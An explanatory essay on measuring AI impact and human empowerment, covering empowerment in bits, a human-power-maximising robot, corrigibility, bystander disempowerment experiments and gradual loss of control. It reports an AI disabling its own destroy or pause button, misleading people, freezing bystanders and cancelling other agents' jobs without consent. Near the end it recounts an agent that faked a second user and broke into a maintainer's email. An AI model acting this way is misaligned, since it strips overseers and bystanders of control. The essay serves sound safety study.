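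Raising a human's empowerment has the same weakness. If an assistant disconnects its own off-switch and gives you ten new lamp switches, you lose one bit of empowerment and gain ten.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case of this kind, in which a person has one of four goals and can make three moves. One interface gives them seven switches that affect none of the goals. At each move they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other interface lets them reach whichever goal they have, but it allows only 13 different courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the interface with the useless switches.

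Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments that had no useless switches or swapped connections. In 58 per cent of them, the situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. In the rest, the situation with the most goal revelation was usually near the top on empowerment. So bits may be a fair guide to control when nothing is distorting them, but an assistant that earns reward for bits has a reason to distort them.

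As with relative reachability, a designer could give more weight to outcomes that matter more, but the measure would then depend on human values.

### Keeping every option open

An assistant that maximises someone's empowerment may also get in their way. Krakovna and colleagues say that an AI has an *interference incentive* if it could get more reward by departing from the baseline than by following it, even with no task to do. Suppose you have a corkscrew and a full bottle of wine. You can open the bottle or leave it closed, and that choice gives you one bit of empowerment. Once you open the bottle, you can't close it again, so you lose that bit. The assistant therefore gains by delaying you, perhaps by filling your glass with something else.

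Many of the things people value most reduce their options, and a measure that counts only options records this as a loss. Myers and colleagues regard this as perhaps the main risk of their approach. For example, a family with a new child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

A designer could instead penalise the AI only when it lowers empowerment below a do-nothing baseline, which removes its reason to keep you from the wine. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty misses side effects that replace one option with another. In their example, an AI takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. Empowerment could stay the same, so the AI may get no penalty for the broken vase.

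The same could happen in the lift. If the AI bricks up your study and connects the study's button to a broom cupboard, you can still choose between four rooms, so you still have 2 bits. Relative reachability would penalise this, because you can no longer reach the study. You also still had 2 bits after the AI refitted every room, which seems right if it only changed the wallpaper, but not if it turned your bedroom into an office.

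## A robot told to maximise human power

If an AI secretly swaps where two of a lift's four buttons take you, your empowerment stays at 2 bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of power that falls in this case, because it depends on whether people reach their goals. The paper also describes a robot whose only aim is to keep that measure high for everyone its actions affect. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formulas from a list of principles and works out how the robot would behave.

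The robot has a list of goals that a person might have, but it never tries to find out what anyone actually wants. A goal is any set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which you are in the study. The robot also has a model of how people with each goal would behave, including their habits, mistakes and false beliefs.

### One person's power

The measure starts with a person's capability, C, for a single goal:

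C(goal) = 1 if the person has reached the goal

C(goal) = γ × (expected C(goal) one step later) if they haven't

C is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted by γ for each step of delay because the goal may stop mattering before they reach it. Relative reachability uses a similar quantity, but it assumes that the AI heads for the state as well as it can, whereas C assumes that the person heads for the goal and makes their usual mistakes.

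Adding up the goals gives the person's power in bits:

I = log₂ Σ over possible goals of C(goal)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more. If you can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit. If you can only choose between two coin tosses, you have a half chance at each of four outcomes. With ζ at 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits. Without the exponent, both situations would give 1 bit.

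The formula uses a logarithm so that separate choices add up. A choice of four rooms and an unrelated choice of two drinks give 2 + 1 = 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that this formula for I follows from their principles, one of which is that adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. Several formulas for C satisfy their principles, and they chose the simplest.

The table compares the two measures in the lift when ζ is 2 and you get one press. It leaves out discounting and the goal of staying where you are.

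| What the AI does | Empowerment | Power (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Makes every button lead to the same room | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the lift go to a random wrong room three times in ten | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Rewires the buttons at random before each press | 0 | −2 |
| Secretly swaps two buttons for good | 2 | 1 |
| Openly replaces the study with a broom cupboard | 2 | 2 |

After the secret swap, you still reach two of your four possible goals every time and never reach the other two, so the sum is 2 and your power is 1 bit. If you can try again, you lose less. With γ at 0.9 and one extra step to reach each of the swapped rooms, your power is about 1.86 bits.

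Power can also be negative. If the AI rewires the buttons before each press, you reach each room a quarter of the time, whichever button you press. Heitzig and Potham favour a ζ of 2 partly because this case then scores as far below zero as full control scores above it.

In the last row, the new measure has the same problem as empowerment because it counts all goals equally. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Ten lamps provide 10 bits if every combination of on and off is a separate goal, but 1 bit if the only goals are a lit room and a dark one. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and hope to draw the list of goals from what language models know about human goals in general. They also suggest that the robot could give more weight to goals that people probably have. This seems sensible, but it uses some of the knowledge of human values that a goal-agnostic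 measure was meant to avoid.

### Adding up people, moments and chances

The robot affects many people, so it needs a total for all of them:

P = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξI)

Each person's term shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power make up most of the sum. A larger ξ (xi) strengthens this effect. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's bit and raises the other person to 10 bits, the sum is 1.001, and P falls just below 0. No further gain for the second person could bring P back to 0.

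Heitzig and Potham chose a ξ of 1 in 2025 so that the robot would have no reason to take away anyone's last choice between two things. But this protection weakens in a larger group. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot can raise P by taking one person's bit and giving the other two 10 bits each. The 2026 paper proves that one person's last bit is safe against any gains to k others, who also start with 1 bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others requires a ξ of about 20.

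The last formula covers the future and its uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ over moments u of γᵣᵘ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

In this formula, u is the number of steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's own discount, and P is the total power at step u. E averages over the possible futures. The exponent η (eta) makes the robot prefer steady power to power that fluctuates, and ρ (rho) makes it prefer certainty.

For example, let η and ρ both be 1, and ignore the discount. If P is 1 bit at each of two moments, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and L is 0. If P is 0 at one moment and 2 at the other, the sum is 1.25, and L is −0.32. Uncertainty about P also lowers L. At a single moment, L is 1 if P is certain to be 1 bit, but only 0.68 if P is equally likely to be 0 or 2 bits.

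Heitzig and Potham's principles would also allow formulas that favour uneven or risky power, but the researchers ruled these out because they want the robot to guard against disempowerment.

The robot chooses its actions at random, strongly favouring those with higher expected L. With the setting in Heitzig and Potham's simulation, an action with one more bit of expected L than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. They expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, which a robot that maximised it might sacrifice.

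The simulation put a robot in a small grid with a person shut in by a locked door. The person's goal could be any open square, and the robot didn't know which. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid held only one simulated person, and the robot had very few ways to harm them.

### Behaviour proved in small models

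Heitzig and Potham prove four results about how the robot would behave. Each concerns a highly simplified situation with one person.

**How many options to offer.** A robot that maximises empowerment offers as many options as it can. Heitzig and Potham assume instead that people choose less accurately from longer menus. If a menu has k options and the person wants one of them, the chance that they pick it is

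C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) measures how rational the person is. With β at 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. The best number of options is then

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which is about 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2.

| Options | Chance of picking the one you want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
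| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

So the robot doesn't overwhelm people with a hundred options, but they still choose wrongly almost half the time. With ζ at 2, the chance of choosing correctly from the best menu is always close to a half, unless the person chooses nearly at random. A designer who finds this too low can raise ζ. With ζ at 3, the best menu has nine or ten options, and people choose correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

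**Whether to ask for confirmation.** Suppose someone wants the robot to do either A or B, and each thing they say to it has a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake. The robot can act at once or ask for confirmation first. If the person doesn't confirm, they start again. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability for their actual goal is 0.891 if the robot acts at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. If the person is in more of a hurry, with γ at 0.9, the delay outweighs the benefit of catching mistakes, so the robot acts at once.

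Heitzig and Potham's second reason for asking is that an irreversible action ends the person's power to change their mind. Their proof doesn't cover this reason, because the robot in this model maximises only the person's power at the present moment.

**Whether to make promises.** If a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, you have to guess which to press, so your capability for each drink is 0.5 and your power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, your power rises to 1 bit. Your empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because each button reliably produces one drink.

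The more general proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot always takes the best action. Such a robot never loses by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and it usually gains, because the person can plan around the commitment. In the 2025 version, the robot assumed that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham used this assumption to give the robot a reason to rule actions out, not as a realistic picture of people.

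This result brings the measure closer to the epistemic conception, because the robot has a reason to be predictable even though the formulas include no term for prediction. That reason lasts only as long as predictability helps people reach their goals.

In the last model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. A person has 100 bits of power while the robot is helping and 90 bits while it is paused or after someone has destroyed it. A working button adds 1 bit, because the person can choose whether to press it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use it too often.

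Heitzig and Potham put the limit at about one step in 11. Roughly speaking, a button that is always worth 1 bit isn't worth having if it causes a 10-bit loss more than a tenth of the time.

However, this calculation doesn't match their formula for L. It raises the number of bits to a negative power, while the formula raises 2 to minus the number of bits, which gives far more weight to moments of low power. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the formula gives a limit of about one step in 1,000. A robot that added only 1 bit to the person's power would always leave the pause button on, but the more useful a robot is, the less willing it is to let people pause it.

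Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such refusals are bad, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how useful it is. If that estimate is much too high, the robot may disable the pause button just when people need it.

### Effects that Heitzig and Potham expect but haven't proved

Heitzig and Potham make other predictions about the robot without formal analysis. They expect it to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to divide resources equally in most cases. They expect it to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it estimates that the person almost certainly won't. They also warn that it may behave in less welcome ways.

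The robot might mislead people about one another. Suppose two drivers often meet on a narrow mountain road, and each takes the bends too fast because she trusts the other to be careful. If the robot tells each driver that the other is reckless, both slow down. This makes them more likely to stay alive and reach their other goals, so L goes up. On the epistemic conception, both have lost something because each now has a false belief about the other.

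Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot itself predicts. The penalty would apply to the lie about the drivers, but it could fail to apply to a lie that makes itself true. For example, each of two savers may be about to withdraw her money from a bank because she expects the other to do the same. If the robot tells each saver that the other is leaving her money in, both leave it in. Their beliefs now match their behaviour, so the penalty is zero.

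The robot might also make discoveries that only it can understand. Suppose it does research and tells people everything it finds. People gain some power from the few results they can follow, but the robot gains power faster because it can use all of them. Since L includes only human power, the robot has no reason to avoid this. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a powerful robot is a problem if people gain power too. It probably is a problem on the epistemic conception, since people would understand a shrinking share of what was happening around them.

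People may also come to depend on the robot. If it always unlocks the doors, nobody needs to carry a key, and everyone is stuck when it breaks down. To counter this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it has a small chance of breaking down at each step. It would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it. The designers could also make it assume a small chance that it will turn against people and try to reduce their power.

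All these results depend on the robot's model of the world. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, in which people are more capable than they are. The robot could then report high human power while people were struggling. They call for independent researchers to try to break the approach, and for tests with real people in large environments.

### Power over the AI instead of the world

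In the example with the two buttons, control over the robot is worth 2 bits and the person's other power is worth 90 or 100, so the robot will sometimes trade that control for more of the other power. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI that would never make this trade. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, and this is the proposed AI's only goal. It aims to keep a designated person or group, the *principal*, able to understand it, guide it, change it and shut it down.

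The proposal builds on earlier work by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The reasoning is that almost any goal other than correctability gives an AI a motive to resist correction. An AI with the goal of curing cancer can't pursue it while it is off, or after someone changes its goal. An AI whose only goal is correctability has nothing to protect from its principal. It may still have a reason to keep running, since a broken AI can't take instructions, but an order to shut down overrides this.

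Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with dozens of short examples, several of which distinguish power over the AI from power over the world. In one, the AI discovers that rice flour is a cheap and effective treatment for stomach ulcers. It records this in its journal but doesn't tell the principal, because the treatment wouldn't make money and the news would take up the principal's attention. The discovery could give many people more power over their lives, so Heitzig and Potham's robot would have a reason to announce it that the corrigible AI lacks. When the principal finds the entry and asks to hear about such things in future, the AI complies.

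In another example, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes them worse at correcting the AI. The AI could secretly give them a drug that removes the desire to drink. The principal would then be better at correcting the AI, and the AI expects they would later be glad. Potham and Harms think that a corrigible AI would instead suggest that the principal stop drinking and openly offer the drug, because drugging someone without asking might move power from the person to the AI. This is the right answer, but it doesn't follow just from wanting the principal to be good at making corrections. It also requires an account of manipulation, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

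Harms tried to write a formula for this kind of power, and later found that it would reward an AI for ruining the world. In the formula, a person has one set of wishes, but the results are judged by a second set. The AI's score is how good things are when the person's instructions fit the second set, minus how good they are when the instructions fit the person's own wishes. The subtracted case is ordinary life, in which people ask for what they want, so the AI can raise its score by making the world terrible whenever instructions and wishes agree. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this particular flaw because it doesn't subtract a case like this.

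The corrigible AI is also more open with its principal than Heitzig and Potham's robot needs to be. It reports its own mistakes, keeps its actions easy to follow, and asks for advice before doing anything irreversible. These habits protect the principal's ability to predict, understand and steer the AI. This openness doesn't extend to other people. When armed men come to the door looking for the principal, the AI misleads them without telling an outright lie.

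There is much less evidence for this proposal than for the human-power robot. Potham and Harms present a research plan, with no proofs or experiments. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks or training runs.

How well a corrigible AI behaves also depends on its principal. In one example, the principal orders it to kill a burglar. The AI warns that the act is irreversible and suggests disabling the intruder instead, but obeys when the principal insists. In another, a clinic asks for a schedule that cuts waiting times, and the AI finds that elderly patients need longer to get around the building. Potham and Harms say it shouldn't change the schedule for them, because balancing people's needs is the principal's job. Heitzig and Potham's robot would count the power of the burglar and the patients along with everyone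 else's.

Heitzig and Potham mention a way to combine the two kinds of control. The robot could serve one person, as an ordinary assistant does, but take only those actions that keep total human power from falling in the long run. With ρ at 1, an action passes if

E[2^(−L after the action)] ≤ 2^(−ηP now) / (1 − γᵣ)

The right-hand side is the value the left-hand side would have if people's present power lasted forever. Used this way, the measure is an impact measure whose baseline is the present level of human power. It could stop an assistant from killing a burglar on its user's orders. But like other measures that use the present as a baseline, it gives odd results when things are about to change anyway. If a flood will leave everyone with less power whatever the robot does, no action passes the test, including doing nothing.

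## One person helped and another blocked: whose control counts

Most assistants work for one person, but other people are usually around. Suppose a hospital robot clears a corridor for a nurse and leaves a trolley in front of a patient's door. Heitzig and Potham's robot would have a reason to avoid blocking the door, because its aim includes the patient's power. A robot that maximises only the nurse's empowerment would have no such reason, even though this kind of aim was supposed to be safe because it assumes nothing about anyone's goals.

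Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how often an assistant that helps one person disempowers another. They call the person being helped the *user* and anyone else in the same space a *bystander*. The problem is likely to arise in care work. Carers often want to give someone more independence in general, not just help with one task, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. That makes empowerment a natural aim for a care robot, but pursuing it could disempower relatives or other carers in the room.

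### What the bystander loses

The measure starts from effective empowerment, the number of bits that a person's actual actions carry about what follows. For the bystander, it adds this up over time and compares two assistants:

J = expected Σ over steps t of γᵗ × (bystander's effective empowerment at step t)

bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

The reference assistant acts at random in the same place, with the same people. A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

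For example, suppose the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment at each of 50 steps when the assistant acts at random, for a total of 100, ignoring the discount. The trained assistant leaves them alone for ten steps, then pushes a box into their doorway, which cuts them to 1 bit for the remaining 40. Their total is now 20 + 40 = 60, so the disempowerment is 40, whether or not the assistant meant to block them.

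Yang and colleagues also prove when this must happen. They call an action a *trade-off action* if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, both compared with the reference. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses more from these extra choices than they gain from everything else the assistant does differently. For example, if three extra trade-off actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits, gains of up to 5 bits elsewhere can't make up for the total loss of at least 6 bits.

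This is nearly trivial, since it amounts to saying that someone whose losses exceed their gains is worse off. But it helps identify actions that benefit one person at another's expense. The clearest examples close a bottleneck, such as a narrow hallway, in a way that gives the user more room and the bystander less.

### Four kinds of assistant

The experiments took place in small grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Each person walks towards a goal square and earns a point on reaching it, and in most tests a new goal then appears somewhere else. The two people don't compete for points. Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four levels of capability and first tried each one in a layout they designed by hand.

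| What the assistant can do | What happened in the hand-made layout |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It shut the bystander in a hallway with a box |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body | It disempowered the bystander |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

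In the first layout, the assistant pushed a box to the right, which gave the user more room but blocked the hallway. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box where it was. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. It caused the bystander's loss only because its objective gave it no reason not to.

The second layout gives a reason not to rely on weaker assistants for safety. Without the ability to pull boxes, the assistant was less useful but not much safer for the bystander, and some of its pushes became permanent.

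Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first layout, keeping the walls and boxes in place but moving the goals and a key that people had to collect before entering a goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The disempowerment came from the shape of the space, and it made no difference whether the user and the bystander wanted the same square or different ones.

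Hand-made layouts can show only that bystander disempowerment is possible, so the main test used 400 random layouts. It covered all four capability levels and two objectives, which were empowering the user and helping the user reach their particular goal (goal inference). The bystander was disempowered in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the capability level and objective.

The assistant that could freeze people produced both extremes, disempowering the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts under goal inference and 27 per cent under empowerment maximisation. Its abilities were the same in both cases, so the difference came from its objective. Greater capability didn't always increase disempowerment, and Yang and colleagues suggest that with the right objective, a more capable assistant can help the user while doing less harm to others.

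There are only hypotheses about why the objective matters so much. An assistant that cares about one destination may gain by freezing anyone who could get in the way. An assistant that wants the user to have many places to go has to open up the space around them, and some of that space is probably useful to the bystander too. This explanation is incomplete, because in the hand-made layout the assistant learned to freeze the bystander when trained on the empowerment objective alone. Empowerment can also reward freezing, at least where space is tight, because a bystander who may step into the hallway at any moment makes the results of the user's moves less predictable.

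The 27 per cent figure may be low partly because the trained assistant is compared with a random one. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander for no reason, so a trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone can do better. This wouldn't explain the gap between the two objectives, since both are compared with the same random assistant, but it makes 27 per cent hard to compare with the rates for assistants that can't freeze anyone. The rate might be higher if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

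### Still reachable, but not by you

Relative reachability could miss much of this. Suppose an assistant reprograms the lift in your building to work only with your neighbour's key card. You still get to all four rooms sometimes, by riding along with your neighbour. Every earlier possible state remains possible, so a measure of reachable states may not change. But your own button presses now do nothing, so your empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 0.

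The box in the hallway is a similar case, because Krakovna and colleagues measure what the AI can reach, not what the bystander can. An assistant that can pull boxes could reopen the hallway at any time, so without a discount for delay, it gets no penalty for blocking it. The bystander can't move the box and has to wait for an assistant that has no reason to come back. If the assistant could only push boxes, the box might be stuck for good, and relative reachability would penalize that.

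Freezing is even harder to detect by counting states. After four steps the bystander can move again, and every square is as reachable as before, but their choices have no effect while they are frozen. An assistant that froze them again each time the freeze wore off would leave them with no control, even though the room had hardly changed.

### Counting both people

The simplest remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant trained this way raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The change helped more than Yang and colleagues had expected.

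Across those versions, the bystander earned significantly more points than with the original assistant, and the user earned significantly fewer. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user still got some help. Whether this trade-off is a good one depends on whom the assistant is for. Someone who buys a care robot for their father may not want it to help him and a lodger equally.

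Adding more people would also be difficult. To work out each bystander's empowerment, the assistant has to know what that person can do, and in a busy corridor it may never have met most of the people there.

Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). But that paper treats the group as a single agent and measures how much everyone's actions together could determine what happens next, rather than summing a value for each agent.

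A staircase lamp with a switch at each end shows the difference. Flipping either switch changes the lamp, so if the other person flips theirs at random, neither person can predict from their own choice whether the lamp will be lit. The sum of their separate control is 0 bits. Together they determine the lamp completely, so the group measure gives 1 bit. The group measure suits the tasks van der Heiden and colleagues studied, in which all the agents shared one reward and had to coordinate, but it suits a user and a bystander less well, because a group can have plenty of control while one of its members has none.

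### From grids to shared budgets

The grids were five squares by five, and the assistant's training signal extended only three steps ahead. The people in the grids followed fixed rules. A real bystander who found a box in the hallway might shout, push back or avoid the robot next time, and might lose less as a result. Yang and colleagues also define empowerment using people's actual behaviour, but their estimate of it assumes that everyone moves at random.

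The layouts also made a strong effect more likely. The program that generated them boxed the user in at the start and kept the remaining boxes out of the bystander's path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The rates are good evidence that helping one person can easily take control away from another, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in a hospital or an office.

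*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence from a more realistic setting. Groups of simulated researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs that was too small for everything they wanted. Each researcher had an AI agent that could cancel or shrink the other agents' jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did this without the other side's consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times, and those built on Claude Opus 5 never did it.

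In another test, personal assistants filled in a shared food order or booked a trip. In 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode a request from another agent's user, for example by taking a requested item off the order. A single agent serving everybody honoured a chosen user's request about twice as often as the teams of assistants did.

These experiments counted finished jobs and granted requests rather than measuring control in bits. An AI judge decided whether there had been consent, and nobody had checked its verdicts against human ones. Still, cancelling a colleague's job overnight is much the same kind of act as pushing a box into their hallway. Runs with such interference usually scored higher on the total value of the work completed, so an assistant judged by the group's total could learn that taking over other people's jobs raises its score.

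### Whose bits, and how many each

Any measure that covers more than one person needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose that without an assistant, the user has 0 bits of control and the bystander has 3, and that the assistant can choose among three plans.

| Plan | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything out of the user's way | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Open one door for the user and two for the bystander | 1 | 4 | 5 |
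| Divide the space evenly | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An assistant that counts only the user's bits clears everything out of the way, while one that adds the bystander's bits to the user's opens the doors. If a designer counts each of the bystander's bits as a fraction λ of one of the user's, the assistant switches from clearing everything to opening the doors when λ passes 0.75, but no value of λ makes it divide the space evenly.

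The even split ranks first only if the weight depends on who is worse off. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this for their caring coefficients. The AI can give more weight to people who expect to do badly, or consider only the person who would do worst. In the example, the even split ranks first once the worse-off person's bits count more than twice as much as the other's. It also ranks first under Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total with ξ at 1.

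But the even split takes one bit of control from the bystander, who never asked for an assistant. A designer who thinks that nobody should lose control to someone else's machine could forbid any plan that leaves the bystander below 3 bits, which permits only the second plan. That rule could, however, keep an assistant from helping someone who urgently needs what a bystander has. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, patients with urgent problems call a fully booked clinic, and the only way to see them in time is to move somebody's routine appointment. The test counts a booking as a success only if the urgent patient is seen in time and the displaced patient gets a new appointment, so the assistant may cause the loss but must repair it.

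None of these rules follows from the definition of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham require their total to treat everyone alike, and they defend its strong protection of the worst-off by appealing to minimal individual rights. That moral argument is reasonable, but someone who thinks an assistant owes more to its own user will reject the requirement to treat everyone alike. Yang and colleagues leave the question open.

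The designer also has to decide whose control counts. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents will give their users more power, uses the right to be forgotten as an example. A person who has an old news story about themselves removed from search results gains control over their own life. The publisher loses some control, and so does anyone who would have searched for the story, including people who don't yet have a reason to look.

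## Gradual loss of human control without one large action

In the examples so far, a single action usually took away someone's control, such as pushing a box into a hallway. People could also lose control through many small actions that somebody asked for. Suppose a family firm hands its work over to AI one task at a time. It starts with the invoices, then adds the ordering, and after five years the AI also handles hiring and prices. Each handover saves money, and nobody regrets it. The family still owns the firm, but no one there can explain its prices or run it for a week without the AI.

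### A request for a terrible scenario with little impact

In 2018, Turner posted a list of properties that an impact measure should have, such as not depending on human values and being sensitive to irreversible effects. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the list should also require that the AI be able to do things. Shah thought that a penalty so high that the AI never acts would meet every requirement except the one that impact be a natural concept. Turner answered that such a penalty therefore didn't meet the list.

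Shah argued more generally that at least one of three things must be true: impact depends on human values, an impact measure will allow some catastrophe, or the measure will stop the AI from doing anything useful. Shah gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Building it arguably had very little physical impact. But if people had cared enormously about machines not beating them at Go, building it would have been a catastrophe, and a measure that ignored human values would have allowed it.

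Shah also suspected that people in that imaginary world would have found arguments for calling AlphaGo high-impact. Turner doubted that anything could refute such a criticism. He asked for a terrible scenario with low *objective* impact, meaning impact measured without reference to human values, and said he had yet to see one. His request was reasonable because people don't actually care that much about Go.

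One commenter suggested an AI that releases a second program, which spreads through space, uses only resources that would otherwise go to waste, and cancels any effect the measure would register. Turner replied that attainable utility preservation would penalise this, because the second program would change how well an AI could pursue other goals. The commenter answered that the program could cancel those changes too. This scenario is an example of the old problem of offsetting, and it requires a program that can do almost anything.

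Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a world that changes faster and faster as AI becomes more powerful. People understand less and less of what is going on and have to rely on AI to make any progress, so they no longer choose where they are going. They don't feel able to slow down because they don't believe everyone else will wait. This may end in catastrophe, but not because an AI had a large impact when somebody wanted it to have a small one.

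People in such a world would want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AIs, and all of this help would have a large impact. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcome involves more objective impact than the help people wanted. For example, AI could draft one treaty that ministers can understand and amend, and another that nobody can understand but everyone signs. The two treaties could change the world by about the same amount, so a penalty on the size of the change wouldn't favour the first.

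The epistemic conception does distinguish them, because the people in Christiano's scenario lose their ability to understand and steer events. The scenario therefore meets Turner's request if impact means physical change. It less clearly meets the request if impact means change in what people can achieve, since people who can't steer events have also lost some ability to get what they want.

Christiano did think low impact would be useful in one situation, where everyone had the technology to transform the world quickly but had agreed not to use it. The main danger then would be transforming it by accident. He thought such an agreement was quite unlikely.

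### Whether small budgets stay small

Turner's first reply was that a low-impact agent can push the world only a small amount in any given direction. People would also be less likely to be surprised by a sudden gain in any one agent's abilities. Both effects should slow the loss of control. If the AI can take over only one of the family firm's tasks a month, the family has time to notice what is happening.

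However, an impact measure can register each small loss of control without stopping any of them. Suppose the family's ability to run the firm without AI starts at 100 points and each handover lowers it by 1. If the limit is 2 points per action, 60 handovers all pass, and the family is down to 40. A step-by-step baseline can't register the total because each comparison starts from a firm that has already made the earlier handovers. A baseline fixed five years ago would register it, but would also attribute to the AI any ability the firm lost when skilled employees retired for unrelated reasons.

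Turner's second reply was about many agents acting at once. He wrote that with a good measure, their combined impact would never exceed the sum of their separate budgets. But a million small budgets can add up to a large one, so someone has to limit the total and divide it among the agents.

Making a measure add up in this way is also hard. The two car-painting AIs each scored close to zero because each assumed that the other would do the job. The opposite assumption also causes trouble. Suppose only the firm's bookkeeper and its sales manager can spot a wrong invoice, and two AIs could each replace one of them. If each AI assumes that the other person is leaving, both count the whole loss and may refuse the work, even though one of them could safely have done it. Turner said a good measure would add up safely, but didn't show in the exchange that his own measure did.

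His last suggestion was to use low-impact AIs as advisers that answer technical questions, including questions about how to align more powerful systems. He conceded that using their answers wouldn't obviously be low-impact, and said he planned to explain how to overcome this problem. Advice has its effects through what people do with it. A penalty that counts those effects discourages the most useful answers, but one that leaves them out allows an adviser to tell the family what to charge every morning, and the family can follow the advice every time. The family still makes the final decision on prices but understands them no better than if the AI had set them.

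Turner later spent five minutes listing reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures, including only those he agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. One was that it isn't clear how these measures prevent the kind of gradual drift Christiano described. Another was that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety, and the first person to weaken the penalty too far, or drop it, could make everyone else's caution useless.

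Turner's replies don't address cases where people want each small action. The family could have refused any of the 60 handovers, and an AI that asked permission each time would have received it.

### What Christiano expects now

In 2018, Christiano doubted that alignment would fail "with a bang" and thought the world would more likely drift off course over a few months or years. He now emphasises a faster danger. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

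Christiano gave shorter-term figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Without a slowdown, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He thought people were quite likely to lose control at some point during a rapid burst of progress leading to it.

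The behaviour that worries him also looks less like drift. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his account of a safety evaluation in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the human maintainer obstructed it, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. Each of these is a distinct action, and a rule against them is easy to state.

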